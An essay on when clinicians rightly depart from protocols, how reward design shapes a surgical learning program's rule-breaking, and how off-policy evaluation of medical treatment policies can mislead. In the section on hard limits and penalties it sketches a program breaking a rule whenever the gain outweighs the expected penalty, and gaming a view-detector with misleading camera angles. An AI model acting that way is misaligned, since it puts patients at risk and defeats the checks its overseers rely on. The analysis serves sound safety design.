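A surgeon has dissected for an hour around a badly inflamed gallbladder and still cannot obtain the critical view of safety, which she needs to identify the cystic duct. The standard operation is to remove the whole gallbladder. Instead, she opens it, takes out the stones and most of the wall, and leaves the part nearest the duct in place. The remnant may leak bile or form new stones, but she has avoided cutting near the main ducts. The first surgeons who did this were departing from the standard operation, and guidelines later adopted partial removal for difficult cases.

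A learning program would have learned to avoid partial removal if it had treated every departure from a rule as a fault. Accepting every departure would also have led it to copy surgeons' careless shortcuts.

### Deviation, error, shortcut and exception

In a *deviation*, a clinician who knows the protocol departs from it on purpose because following it looks worse for this patient. In an *error*, the clinician means to follow the protocol and fails. A *habitual shortcut* is deliberate, like a deviation, but comes from the clinician's routine rather than anything about the patient. An *exception* is a departure from usual practice that the protocol permits.

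| During a gallbladder removal | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon cannot obtain the view and removes only part of the gallbladder, before guidelines allow it | Deviation | Full removal looks too dangerous for this patient |
| The surgeon does the same after guidelines allow it | Exception | The protocol now covers the case |
| The surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it | Error | The surgeon believes the view is clear |
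| The surgeon clips the duct without first clearing the tissue, as usual | Habitual shortcut | It saves time and has gone well before |

These categories describe what the surgeon knew and intended, so a deviation can still be a bad decision and a shortcut can be harmless. Hospital files often record only what the surgeon did. If a file lists a partial removal without a reason, a reader can't tell whether the anatomy ruled out a full removal or the surgeon was running late.

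### The broken leg and the hidden duct

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for discretion in 1954. Suppose a formula that is right in most weeks predicts that a professor will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for its designers to have included them, but their effect is obvious.

The surgeon with the hidden duct also knows something that the protocol for full removal did not allow for. Her reason is easier to dispute than the broken leg in Meehl's case, though, because another surgeon might think that ten more minutes of dissection would reveal the duct.

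Before surgeons can deviate sensibly, they have to notice that an operation has stopped being routine. *Slowing down when you should* (2007) treats this as a central part of expertise. Experts do many tasks automatically, and their judgement lies partly in switching to slower, more effortful thinking when a case requires it. For *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (2010), Moulton, Regehr and colleagues interviewed 28 surgeons for an hour each about what this switch looks like in practice. In *Contextualizing the Use of Heuristics and Biases* (2010), Leung and Moulton look at surgeons who fail to slow down. They note that mental shortcuts usually produce sound judgements faster than analysis does, but can also cause errors.

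Interviews show how surgeons describe slowing down, but not whether they do it in the right cases. St-Martin came closer to testing this by having ten expert surgeons watch the same edited videos of gallbladder removals, an operation each had done more than 250 times. The surgeons thought aloud as if watching the operation live. They agreed closely on some "moments of concern", but the main finding was how much those moments varied between them. St-Martin concludes that a gold standard of surgical judgement might not exist.

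This complicates training a program on experts, because the program would learn a different sense of danger from each of them. St-Martin also points out that a surgeon can notice and avoid a critical structure without any visible action. A program that learned only from video would miss such decisions.

### Seeing exceptions that are not there

Meehl thought that clinicians relied on their intuition far too much. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes his review of about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical ones. The statistical forecasts were more accurate in almost every case, although the clinicians had more information. A later review covered 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63 of them, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 65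 showed no difference.

If broken legs were common and people recognised them reliably, clinicians should have won more often. One reason they did not is that people often judge the same case differently on different days. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians used personality tests to diagnose patients, and the researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were built from. This is encouraging for imitation learning, because a program that copies a surgeon's usual behaviour leaves out much of the surgeon's random variation. But it would also leave out the surgeon's good exceptions, unless the data contained the reasons for them.

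People can also be good at recognising exceptions and still identify too many. In the next table, which uses invented figures, an expert recognises 90 percent of true exceptions but mistakes 10 percent of ordinary cases for exceptions.

| In 1,000 operations | If 1 in 100 is a true exception | If 1 in 10 is a true exception |
|---|---|---|
| True exceptions recognised | 9 of 10 | 90 of 100 |
| Ordinary cases taken for exceptions | 99 of 990 | 90 of 900 |
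| Share of deviations that were justified | 8% | 50% |

When exceptions are rare, deviating does more good than harm only if a justified deviation helps more than 11 times as much as an unneeded one hurts. Partial gallbladder removal is closer to the right-hand column, because surgeons fail to obtain the critical view in about one operation in ten. The potential harms also favour it, since an unneeded partial removal leaves a remnant that may cause trouble, while attempting full removal in the wrong case may seriously injure a bile duct. A surgeon who was right to choose partial removal only half the time could therefore reasonably keep choosing it.

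### Whether surgeons get the feedback they need

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often excellent. They still agreed that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The situation must offer *valid cues*, signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

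Nurses in neonatal intensive care met these conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests were positive, although at first they could not explain how. Detailed interviews revealed the signs they were using, including some not yet in the medical literature.

Misleading feedback can make experts confident in harmful intuitions. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients on his ward would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

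Kahneman and Klein consider medicine as a whole a fairly predictable environment, but they also argue that professionals, including physicians, usually have real skill in some of their tasks and little in others. The feedback surgeons receive similarly varies from one decision to the next.

| Decision | Feedback | Chance to learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| How hard to pull on tissue | It bleeds or tears within seconds | Good |
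| Whether a tube is the cystic duct | Further dissection may settle it, but an injury can go unnoticed for days | Mixed |
| Whether to skip the critical view | Most patients do well either way | Poor |
| Whether to switch to partial removal | Nobody learns whether more dissection would have revealed the duct | Poor |

Surgeons therefore have good reason to trust their manual skill, but much less reason to trust their sense of which rules they can safely break. If a patient recovers after a partial removal, the surgeon may take this as proof that she chose well, but the patient might also have recovered after a full one. Kahneman and Klein found that people cannot reliably tell a skilled intuition from a lucky one by how it feels, so her confidence is not a good guide. Colleagues could supply some of the missing feedback by reviewing recorded operations, though St-Martin's ten surgeons would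 probably have disagreed about many of them.

A program trained on outcomes draws on many more cases than any surgeon sees, but it has no more information than she does about what further dissection would have revealed.

### Doctors who knew the guideline and did not follow it

In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) measured deviations in the decision whether to prescribe warfarin to patients with atrial fibrillation, a decision that leaves a clear record. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Warfarin lowers that risk by reducing clotting, but it can cause dangerous bleeding. The CHADS2 score estimates a patient's risk of stroke by giving one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. American guidelines have recommended basing treatment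 on the score since 2006.

The researchers studied nearly 5,800 doctors and 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US veterans' health system. They counted a doctor as aware of the score from the first time it appeared in that doctor's notes, so they could distinguish doctors who knowingly departed from the guideline from those who didn't know about the score. Doctors who knew about the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases.

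To judge these departures, Abaluck and colleagues used eight randomised trials to estimate how much warfarin would help different patients. It lowered stroke risk by about 4 percentage points in patients who benefited little and 10 points in those who benefited a lot. Doctors' prescribing hardly followed these differences, and in the researchers' model it was about as well targeted as prescribing at random. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 18 percent more strokes for each bleed caused, while making every doctor aware of the score would have prevented only 1 percent more.

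On this evidence, most of the deviations were mistakes, assuming that doctors were not acting on relevant information missing from the trials. In *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, slides for a 2025 conference, the same researchers came to a very different view. The trials had not shown which patients bled because of warfarin. Among the veterans, those who would benefit most from the drug also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding without it.

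In an invented example with two patients, warfarin prevents 8 strokes per 100 people like the first and 4 per 100 like the second, and a bleed counts as much as a stroke.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes prevented per 100 | 8 | 4 |
| Net benefit if the drug causes 4 bleeds per 100 in both | 4 | 0 |
| Net benefit if it causes 7 in the first and 1 in the second | 1 | 3 |

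A guideline based on stroke risk puts the first patient ahead in both situations, but in the second situation a doctor is right to prefer treating the second patient. Abaluck and colleagues found that none of the doctors in their model did better than the score if the harm from bleeding is unrelated to the benefit, but more than 90 percent did if the harm rises in proportion to bleeding risk. The trials cannot show which assumption is true. In an abstract of the newer work, Chan, one of the researchers, adds that following known guidelines may be worse than treating patients at random. Ranking patients by how likely doctors in general were to treat them did better than strictly following the guidelines.

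The newer work has appeared only as slides and an abstract, so it may change again. For now, the safest reading is that doctors deviated often and that nobody knows whether they were wrong to. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2021) compared how closely doctors and their close relatives in Sweden followed 63 medication guidelines with how closely everyone else did. Abaluck and colleagues take the results to suggest that experts deviate even in their own care. If so, many doctors sincerely believe in their deviations, though they may still be wrong.

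The 40 percent figure is weak evidence about surgery, because a surgeon can see the tissue that makes a case unusual, while a doctor who prescribes warfarin never learns which strokes it prevented. Surgeons also don't have eight randomised trials of the critical view to check deviations against. The reversal between the two papers is more relevant, because it happened when a guideline tracked one harm and left out another. A rule for preventing bile duct injury could have the same fault if it keeps a patient with a weak heart under anaesthetic for another hour.

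### Prescribing outside the guidelines

Cuddy and Currie (2020), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, compared a strict rule, a looser one and no rule. They followed 45,223 privately insured American children for two years after their first claim, at ages 10 to 17, for anxiety, depression or a related disorder. Some children received drugs that the Food and Drug Administration had approved for their condition and age. Others received "grey-area" drugs, which lacked that approval but were consistent with professional guidelines. A third group received "red-flag" drugs, such as antipsychotics, that met neither standard.

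Doctors tend to give drugs to the sickest children, so a simple comparison made drug treatment in general look harmful, with more self-harm, more hospital care and higher costs. To correct for this, Cuddy and Currie used differences in local prescribing habits. If doctors in one area prefer a certain kind of drug, a child there is more likely to receive it for reasons unrelated to how sick the child is. With this correction, drug treatment lowered costs and had no clear effect on self-harm or hospital care.

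The kind of drug mattered more. The table gives the estimates over two years from a 2022 revision of the paper.

| Drugs | Self-harm | Emergency or hospital care | Average health care costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA-approved | 3.8% | 26.8% | $9,656 |
| Grey-area | 4.9% | 18.6% | $1,745 |
| Red-flag | 5.7% | 33.6% | $9,557 |

The looser rule gave doctors more drugs to try, and children treated under it needed the least hospital care and cost the least to treat. Their rate of self-harm was not significantly higher, and the early advantage of approved drugs on this measure was no longer significant after two years. Children whose prescriptions fell outside both sets of rules did badly. The summary of the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, *Rules versus Discretion* (2026), emphasizes this last finding most.

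The method can only measure the effect on children whose treatment depended on where they lived. A child with an unusual condition who would have received a red-flag drug anywhere does not affect the estimate. The study is therefore good evidence against the shortcut of prescribing such drugs out of local habit, but it provides little evidence about deviations in which a doctor has a specific reason to prescribe one to a particular child.

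The same method could work in surgery, since some surgeons probably turn to partial removal sooner than others. It would be less convincing, because surgeons who often choose partial removal may also be less skilled at dissection, and their lower skill would affect patients directly. The success of the looser rule may apply better to surgery. It suggests giving clinicians a list of acceptable alternatives, as the guidelines did when they adopted partial removal.

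### Why outcomes mislead in both directions

Experts tend to deviate from the rules in difficult cases, so their deviations look dangerous. This is confounding by indication again. In an invented set of 1,000 gallbladder operations, 100 are difficult, and surgeons switch to partial removal in 80 of those. Serious harm follows 5 percent of the partial removals, 10 percent of the difficult full removals and 1 percent of the easy full removals. The overall rate for full removals is 1.2 percent (11 of 920), so partial removal looks four times as dangerous, although it halves the risk in difficult cases.

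The opposite bias makes shortcuts look safer than they are, because a surgeon is most likely to skip a precaution when the operation looks easy. In the next invented example, skipping the critical view doubles the risk of a bile duct injury in easy operations, and nobody skips it in difficult ones.

| | Operations | Injuries | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| View obtained, difficult | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
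| View obtained, easy | 4,500 | 9 | 0.2% |
| View skipped, easy | 4,500 | 18 | 0.4% |
| All with the view | 5,500 | 29 | 0.53% |
| All without the view | 4,500 | 18 | 0.40% |

Skipping the view appears to be the safer choice, and an individual surgeon's own record is too short to correct that impression.

A program that learned from both sets of records without knowing which operations were difficult would avoid the justified deviation and adopt the dangerous shortcut. To prevent this, surgeons would have to record how difficult each operation is before deciding what to do, and then record the reason for any deviation. If they grade the difficulty afterwards, a surgeon whose patient was injured may remember the anatomy as worse than it was.

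### Hard limits, penalties and examples

Designers build a stop rule into a learning program as a hard limit on its options. They usually build in a threshold as a penalty, which subtracts points for breaking the rule or for the harm the rule should prevent. They can also leave the rule out and give the program examples from surgeons who mostly followed it.

Penalties seem to offer the best of both, because the program can still deviate when it has a good enough reason. The trouble is that the reward also determines what counts as good enough. Suppose a program loses 100 points for cutting the wrong duct and gains 0.2 points for finishing sooner. It estimates that clipping without a clear view has a probability of 0.001 of cutting the wrong duct. The expected cost is

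100 × 0.001 = 0.1 points,

which is less than the gain of 0.2, so the program clips. Over 10,000 such operations it would gain 2,000 points, lose 1,000 and injure ten patients.

If the estimated probability is right, a penalty above 200 points would make waiting the better choice. But a record of no injuries in 1,000 operations does not rule out a true rate of 0.003. At that rate, the expected penalty is 0.3 points under the existing penalty, and waiting would have had the higher expected reward. With a penalty of a million points, the program might not operate at all, because almost any operation carries some small risk to the duct.

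The designers could instead subtract the 100 points every time the program clips without a clear view, whether or not the patient is injured. The penalty is then certain and far larger than the gain. This works only if something reliably detects an unclear view. If software judges the view from the camera image, the program could learn to find angles that the software classifies as clear even when they aren't.

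Zhao argues that designers should not represent absolute clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because an optimised program can still break them when the expected gain outweighs the penalty. A limit on average harm has a similar weakness when violations are rare and severe. Under a limit of one injury per 1,000 operations, a program could expose one patient in every 100 to a 10 percent risk of injury, provided the other 99 faced no risk.

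No reward can outweigh a hard limit, but the limit can also block good deviations, so its wording matters. "Always remove the whole gallbladder" would have ruled out partial removal, while "Never cut a duct before the view is clear" would have allowed it. Limits are safer when they forbid an irreversible step than when they require the operation to end in a certain way. They should also leave the program an alternative, such as stopping, calling for help or proposing an open operation. Otherwise, a program forbidden to clip the duct might keep dissecting.

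A program can also be limited to treatments that clinicians have used before. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used intensive care records of patients with low blood pressure. Its program could choose a treatment only if clinicians had used it in at least 20 similar situations. It made recommendations only where more than one treatment met this condition, meaning that clinicians treated similar patients differently. Grouping these cases left 33 kinds of situation, few enough for a specialist to inspect one by one. This approach would exclude many reckless treatments, but it would also have excluded partial gallbladder removal until surgeons had done it 20 times in similar cases.

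Imitation also handles deviations badly when the reason for them is missing from the data. Suppose that, among operations that look identical in the data, surgeons choose partial removal in 8 percent because of something they can feel. A program that always takes the most common action will never choose partial removal, while one that copies the surgeons' frequencies will choose it in 8 percent of those operations but will pick the patients at random.

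| | If breaking the rule earns more reward | If the rule is wrong for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The program still obeys | Only a person can deviate |
| Penalty | The program breaks the rule once the gain exceeds the expected cost | The program can deviate, if its estimates are right |
| Examples | Reward plays no part | The program deviates only for reasons the data contain |

A hard limit that a person can override is the best choice for an irreversible step, such as cutting a duct. Penalties are better for rules that good surgeons break often and briefly, such as a blood pressure threshold.

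### What a system that proposes a deviation should have to show

A program under a hard limit can still propose a deviation and leave the decision to the surgeon. It should need much stronger evidence to propose removing a protection than to propose more caution. Wrongly advising the surgeon to stop and switch to partial removal usually does the patient little harm, whereas a mistake in advising the surgeon to clip without the view could injure the patient for life. There is a good case for not letting a program give that advice at all.

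The surgeon in the operating room needs to know which rule the program recommends breaking and what it detected in this patient that makes the rule a bad fit. She should be able to check that evidence herself, such as scar tissue covering the duct on the camera image. She also needs to know what the program recommends instead, how many similar cases its estimate is based on, and what would happen if it were wrong. A fluent explanation is not enough because, as Zhao notes, it can sound plausible without reflecting what caused the recommendation.

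A surgeon's approval is a weak safeguard by itself. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less watchful when an algorithm is in charge. The hospital should keep every proposal, including the ones surgeons rejected, and have people who did not build the program review them. Zhao recommends recording how the program presented its advice, how quickly clinicians responded and when they overrode it. Surgeons who accept nearly every proposal within seconds are probably not checking them.

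Reviewers should also ask how often the program wrongly flags ordinary cases as exceptions. Suppose one case in 100 is a true exception and the program flags 90 percent of these. For at least half its proposals to be justified, it can wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary case in 110. A developer should have to demonstrate that rate on operations new to the program. Experts who do not know the results should decide which cases were exceptions, and several would have to judge each case because experts disagree about danger.

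The surgeon has to tell the patient about possible deviations before the operation, because nobody can ask the patient for consent once the anaesthetic has started. She can explain, for example, that she may leave part of the gallbladder behind and that a program may advise her on when to do so. If the program keeps proposing the same deviation for the same reason, the proposal should go to the people who write the guideline, who can test whether it should become an exception that every surgeon may use.

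## What records of past operations can show about a new policy

Hospitals hold records of many thousands of operations, so designers can assess a new policy before exposing any patient to it. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these records, in which surgeons followed their own judgement, to estimate how patients would have fared under the new policy. The records show the result of an action the policy recommends only where the surgeon took that action, so designers have to infer the result in all other cases.

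### Reweighting past operations

*Importance sampling* keeps the operations in which surgeons did what the new policy recommends, and gives more weight to those in which that choice was unusual. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, define the weight of a patient's record as a product of ratios, one for each decision:

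w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂) / π_old(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π_new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and π_old(a|s) is the probability that clinicians chose it. The estimate of the new policy's average reward is the mean, over all patients, of each patient's reward multiplied by their weight.

In an invented case with three decisions, the surgeon did exactly what the new policy recommends.

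| Decision | Choice | How often surgeons choose this in the same state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scar tissue hides the duct | Convert to open surgery | 50% | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
| The liver bed bleeds | Give fluid | 80% | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 |
| The operation is ending | Leave a drain | 40% | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 |

The weight is 2 × 1.25 × 2.5 = 6.25. Surgeons make all three of the policy's choices in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 16 percent of such operations, so weighting each matching record by 6.25 makes 16 records count as 100. If the surgeon had left out the drain, the last ratio would be 0, and so would the weight of the whole record.

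If 15 of the 16 patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 15 × 6.25 / 100, or about 94 percent, and one more death would lower it by about six points. If 18 records matched and all 18 patients survived, the estimate would be an impossible 112.5 percent. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which lowers the estimate to 100 percent but introduces some bias. When Gottesman and colleagues tried the unweighted version on sepsis records, the estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. They warn that errors this large are also a reason to distrust the weighted version.

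The method requires the true probability of each choice the clinicians made. When surgeons choose for reasons nobody recorded, the ratios are wrong for individual patients and confounding by indication remains in the estimate.

### How quickly the evidence runs out

Most operations involve more than three recorded decisions. Adiyeke and colleagues tested their Florida policy for fluids and vasopressors on 15,835 operations, averaging 16 decision points each. Within 30 days, 320 of the patients died. The next table shows how many operations would match a policy at every decision if agreement at each decision were independent of the others. Under that assumption, the matching share is the agreement rate raised to the power of 16.

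| Agreement at each decision | Operations that match throughout | Expected deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13,500 | 272 |
| 90% | 2,900 | 59 |
| 80% | 450 | 9 |
| 69% | 42 | fewer than 1 |

The last row uses the Florida policy's rate of agreement with the anaesthetists on vasopressors. If it used the policy's 41 percent agreement rate on fluids instead, the policy would match the anaesthetists' decisions throughout in fewer than one operation in a million.

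Even with 90 percent agreement, the mortality estimate is uncertain. With 59 deaths among 2,900 patients, the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent, so a policy that prevented a fifth of all deaths would be hard to distinguish from one that prevented none.

Agreement at one decision isn't independent of agreement at the others. A patient whose blood pressure never falls may need no vasopressor in any interval, and a policy that recommends none will match 16 times in a row. Short operations also match more often than long ones. The true number of matching operations is therefore probably higher than in the table, but most of them will be short and uneventful, and a dosing policy has the least to offer in those operations.

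Sepsis records show the same pattern. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data used by Gottesman and colleagues, an average of only 25 kept a weight above zero under the learned policy. These patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even under a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients kept a weight above zero.

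Counting the patients who keep some weight can overstate the evidence, because a few of them may have most of the weight. The *effective sample size* takes this into account:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If nine patients have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 21, the effective sample size is 30² / 450 = 2. The ten patients provide about as much information as two with equal weights.

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, calculated an effective sample size of about 94 for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Long sequences of decisions did not cause this reduction, since each patient had only two decision points, but doctors had prescribed the most common treatment 35 times as often as the rarest.

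Researchers can make the estimates steadier by limiting extreme weights. Adiyeke and colleagues compressed theirs with a logarithm and a further rescaling. This compression removes the property that makes basic importance sampling correct on average, so the steadier estimates may also be more biased.

### Filling the gaps with a model

A *model-based* estimate uses all the records, including those in which the surgeon's actions don't match the new policy. Researchers estimate how patients' conditions change after each action, then simulate what would happen under the new policy. The results are much more stable, but they depend on the model being right about the effects of the actions the policy would take. If surgeons rarely took those actions, there is little data for estimating their effects.

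In the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, the learned policy's simulated results looked implausibly good. Survival scored 100 points and death scored −100, with later results discounted. For a stay of average length, a value of about 50 would mean that every patient survived, but the model estimated the policy's value at about 70.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids some of this optimism by holding the finished policy fixed and training a separate estimate of its value. Reading the value from the Q estimates that produced the policy is likely to overstate it, because Q-learning repeatedly takes the highest estimate available and so tends to select those that are too high by chance. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that this shortcut gave values 5 to 131 times as large as fitted Q-evaluation did.

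*Doubly robust* estimates correct a model's prediction using the matching records. Suppose surgeons converted to open surgery in 20 of 100 similar operations, so each conversion has a weight of 5, and the new policy would always convert. The model predicts 98 percent survival after conversion, or 19.6 survivors among the 20, but only 18 survived. The correction is 5 × (18 − 19.6) / 100 = −0.08, which lowers the estimate to 90 percent.

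A doubly robust estimate is correct on average if either the outcome model or the estimated probabilities of clinicians' choices are right. Both can be wrong if the records omit a reason clinicians had for converting.

A correction also needs matching records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that doubly robust estimates still depend on the effective sample size. When Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted doubly robust estimate, the learned policy appeared to do better than the doctors, but that advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without a model. They suspected that the model's overly high predictions had biased the doubly robust estimate.

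### The AI Clinician and its critics

The same difficulties arise in the debate about the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy that Komorowski and colleagues trained to maximise 90-day survival. According to IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*, they trained it on about 17,000 cases and tested it on another 79,000. It generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received.

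*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) reported that the value of the system's treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of the doctors'. Imperial College London's publicity, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, went further, stating that the system's decisions had matched or improved on the doctors' 98 percent of the time. The records show results only for the treatments patients received, so "improved on" could only refer to an estimate.

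In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues reported training their own model on 5,366 sepsis patients. In most runs, a policy of giving no one fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. They also argued for more attention to short-term goals, such as avoiding low blood pressure, and questioned the quality of the data used for validation.

The AI Clinician's developers replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected that Jeter's group had used a different model and a small part of the data, limited to patients who had received both treatments. This is a fair objection to calling the group's study a failed replication. They also defended the survival reward by citing trials in which blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels improved but survival did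 not, and sometimes got worse.

They correctly explained that weighted importance sampling evaluates the no-treatment policy only on the healthiest patients, because it discards every patient who received a drug. They argued that this could not have happened with the AI Clinician, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. That doesn't help their case much, because a policy that recommends plenty of treatment can still be evaluated mostly on patients who needed little. This happened in the 2018 study by Gottesman and colleagues, which Komorowski and two of his co-authors had also worked on. That study learned a similar policy from some of the same intensive care records. Never treating anyone scored best under weighted importance sampling, and the learned policy was evaluated on just those 25 patients with unusually short stays.

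Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model predicted a mortality of 22.47 percent under the doctors' own policy, close to the actual 22.5 percent. The match is impressive, but it tests the model on what the doctors usually did, so a more relevant check is how often they had taken the recommended actions. They had done so more than 5 percent of the time in 513 of the model's 750 states. Requiring some precedent is a sensible precaution, but an action that doctors take 5 percent of the time still has a ratio of 20. Three such actions in a row give a patient's record a weight of 8,000, enough for that one patient to dominate the result.

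The developers called the system a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for direct use with patients, and said that it needed prospective testing first. Some of them had also contributed to the guidelines on reinforcement learning in healthcare published by Gottesman and colleagues in January 2019. According to Rhee, those guidelines list seven pitfalls of evaluation, including choosing an unsuitable estimator and not checking enough for confounding.

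Later work gave more reason for caution. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) trained a policy and used it to classify 69.9 percent of clinicians' actions as suboptimal, with 99 percent statistical confidence. They also found that learned policies tend to recommend too little treatment. This bias results from confounding by indication when very sick patients are grouped in the same state as healthier ones. The 99 percent confidence accounts for chance but not for this bias. Liu and colleagues reduced the bias by defining states that better separated patients in septic shock from the others.

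Rhee shows that a policy's estimated advantage over doctors can depend on whether the reward accounts for patients' condition on arrival. The policy chose drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, and the reward depended mainly on patients' disability three months later. With an added penalty for early deterioration, Rhee estimated using fitted Q-evaluation that the policy was better than the doctors by 0.0101 (P = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from their condition on arrival and rewarded only the difference between the prediction and the result. With the early penalty corrected in the same way, the estimated advantage fell to 0.0025 (P = 0.29).

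This change should have made no difference. Both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting the same prediction for each patient lowers both values equally. The fall therefore suggests that the original estimate counted differences between patients as an effect of treatment. The evidence is one preprint by a single author at a company, using one country's registry, but the test is easy to repeat. A surgical team could subtract each patient's predicted 30-day survival from the actual outcome before comparing policies.

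Estimates from records also assume that doctors carry out every recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studied what critical care physicians did when they received AI advice on sepsis cases. Experts rated the possible treatments, and the study separated plans mentioned in the advice from plans with neighbouring doses and from all other plans. This design can show whether advice changes a physician's decision even when the physician doesn't follow it, but expert ratings can't show whether patients would live.

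Researchers can also keep citing a large estimate after others have questioned it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of clinicians built around the AI Clinician, cites an estimate that such models could reduce sepsis mortality from around 13 to around 5 percent, or from about three deaths to one in a group of 25 patients.

### When doctors happen to agree with the program

Many studies support a learned policy with the simpler argument that patients did best when their doctors' doses were close to the program's. The AI Clinician's developers reported this for mortality in 2018, and Adiyeke and colleagues reported it for kidney injury in 2026. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an earlier sepsis study that used the same argument. A graph of mortality against the difference between the doctor's dose and the program's is U-shaped, with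 the lowest mortality where the doses match.

Both a good policy and a terrible one could produce this pattern. In the next invented example, the policy is never to give a vasopressor.

| Dose the doctor gave | Patients | Deaths | Distance from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 8 (1%) | None |
| Low | 150 | 9 (6%) | Small |
| High | 50 | 10 (20%) | Large |

Mortality was lowest where doctors followed the policy and rose steadily the further they departed from it. But doctors gave high doses to patients who were close to death. If 60 percent of those 50 patients would have died without the drug, following the policy would have led to 20 more deaths.

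Gottesman and colleagues found this in real data. They drew the graph for their learned policy, for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment, and all three graphs were U-shaped. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Most of the doses the policies could choose were tiny compared with the largest doses doctors gave. The gap between the recommended and actual doses therefore depended mainly on how much the patient had received, which depended on how sick the patient was.

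In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this objection. They trained a policy for tube feeding on records of more than 11,000 intensive care patients. After adjusting for age, sex, weight and a standard severity score, they found higher mortality among patients whose feeding differed more from the policy. They found no such association for differences from a random policy.

This version of the argument is more careful, but a random policy is too easy a comparison. Doctors tend to give unusual care to unusual patients, so any policy that resembles ordinary care could pass this test. Repeating the test with a program that copies the doctors would be more informative. If distance from that program's choices is associated with death just as strongly, the result provides no evidence that the learned policy is better than usual care. Confounding also remains possible after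 adjusting for four factors.

Tan and colleagues recognise that judging a policy only where doctors agreed with it can exaggerate its benefits, so their main result is a doubly robust estimate. They converted this estimate into a mortality rate of 18.8 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for the doctors, using the relationship between estimated value and deaths under the doctors' care. But patients with higher estimated values may have survived more often because they were healthier to begin with, and a new policy would not make its patients healthier on arrival. The four-point difference is therefore a reason to test the policy, but it should not be read as a forecast of how many lives the policy would save.

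### What records can contribute before a trial

It is easier to show from past records that a policy is bad than that it is good. In one experiment, Gottesman and colleagues found that a program tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Hardly any such patients had gone without treatment, so the data held no evidence against the program's optimistic estimate of how they would do. Counting how often clinicians had taken each recommended action would reveal this problem, and a specialist could reject the recommendation at once.

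Repeating the training can also reveal whether a policy depends on arbitrary choices. Gottesman's group sorted the same patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point. The policies from the four later runs agreed with the first on 26 percent of treatments. If a surgical program's advice on when to convert changed that much between runs, the program would be unsafe to use even if its estimated average patient survival were high.

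Researchers should compare several estimators for the same reason. If a policy looks better than surgeons only in a model-based estimate, the advantage may come from the model rather than the policy. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because all the estimators may share the same fault. Zhao recommends treating agreement as a diagnostic check and also reporting the effective sample size and simple clinical comparisons.

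A policy that passes these checks is a candidate for a trial, and the most promising candidates change current practice little. Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies that stay close to it or offer clinicians several acceptable options, because more of the past records can then be used to evaluate them. Liu and colleagues designed their program to show doctors which doses it accepted, which it rejected and which were absent from the data.

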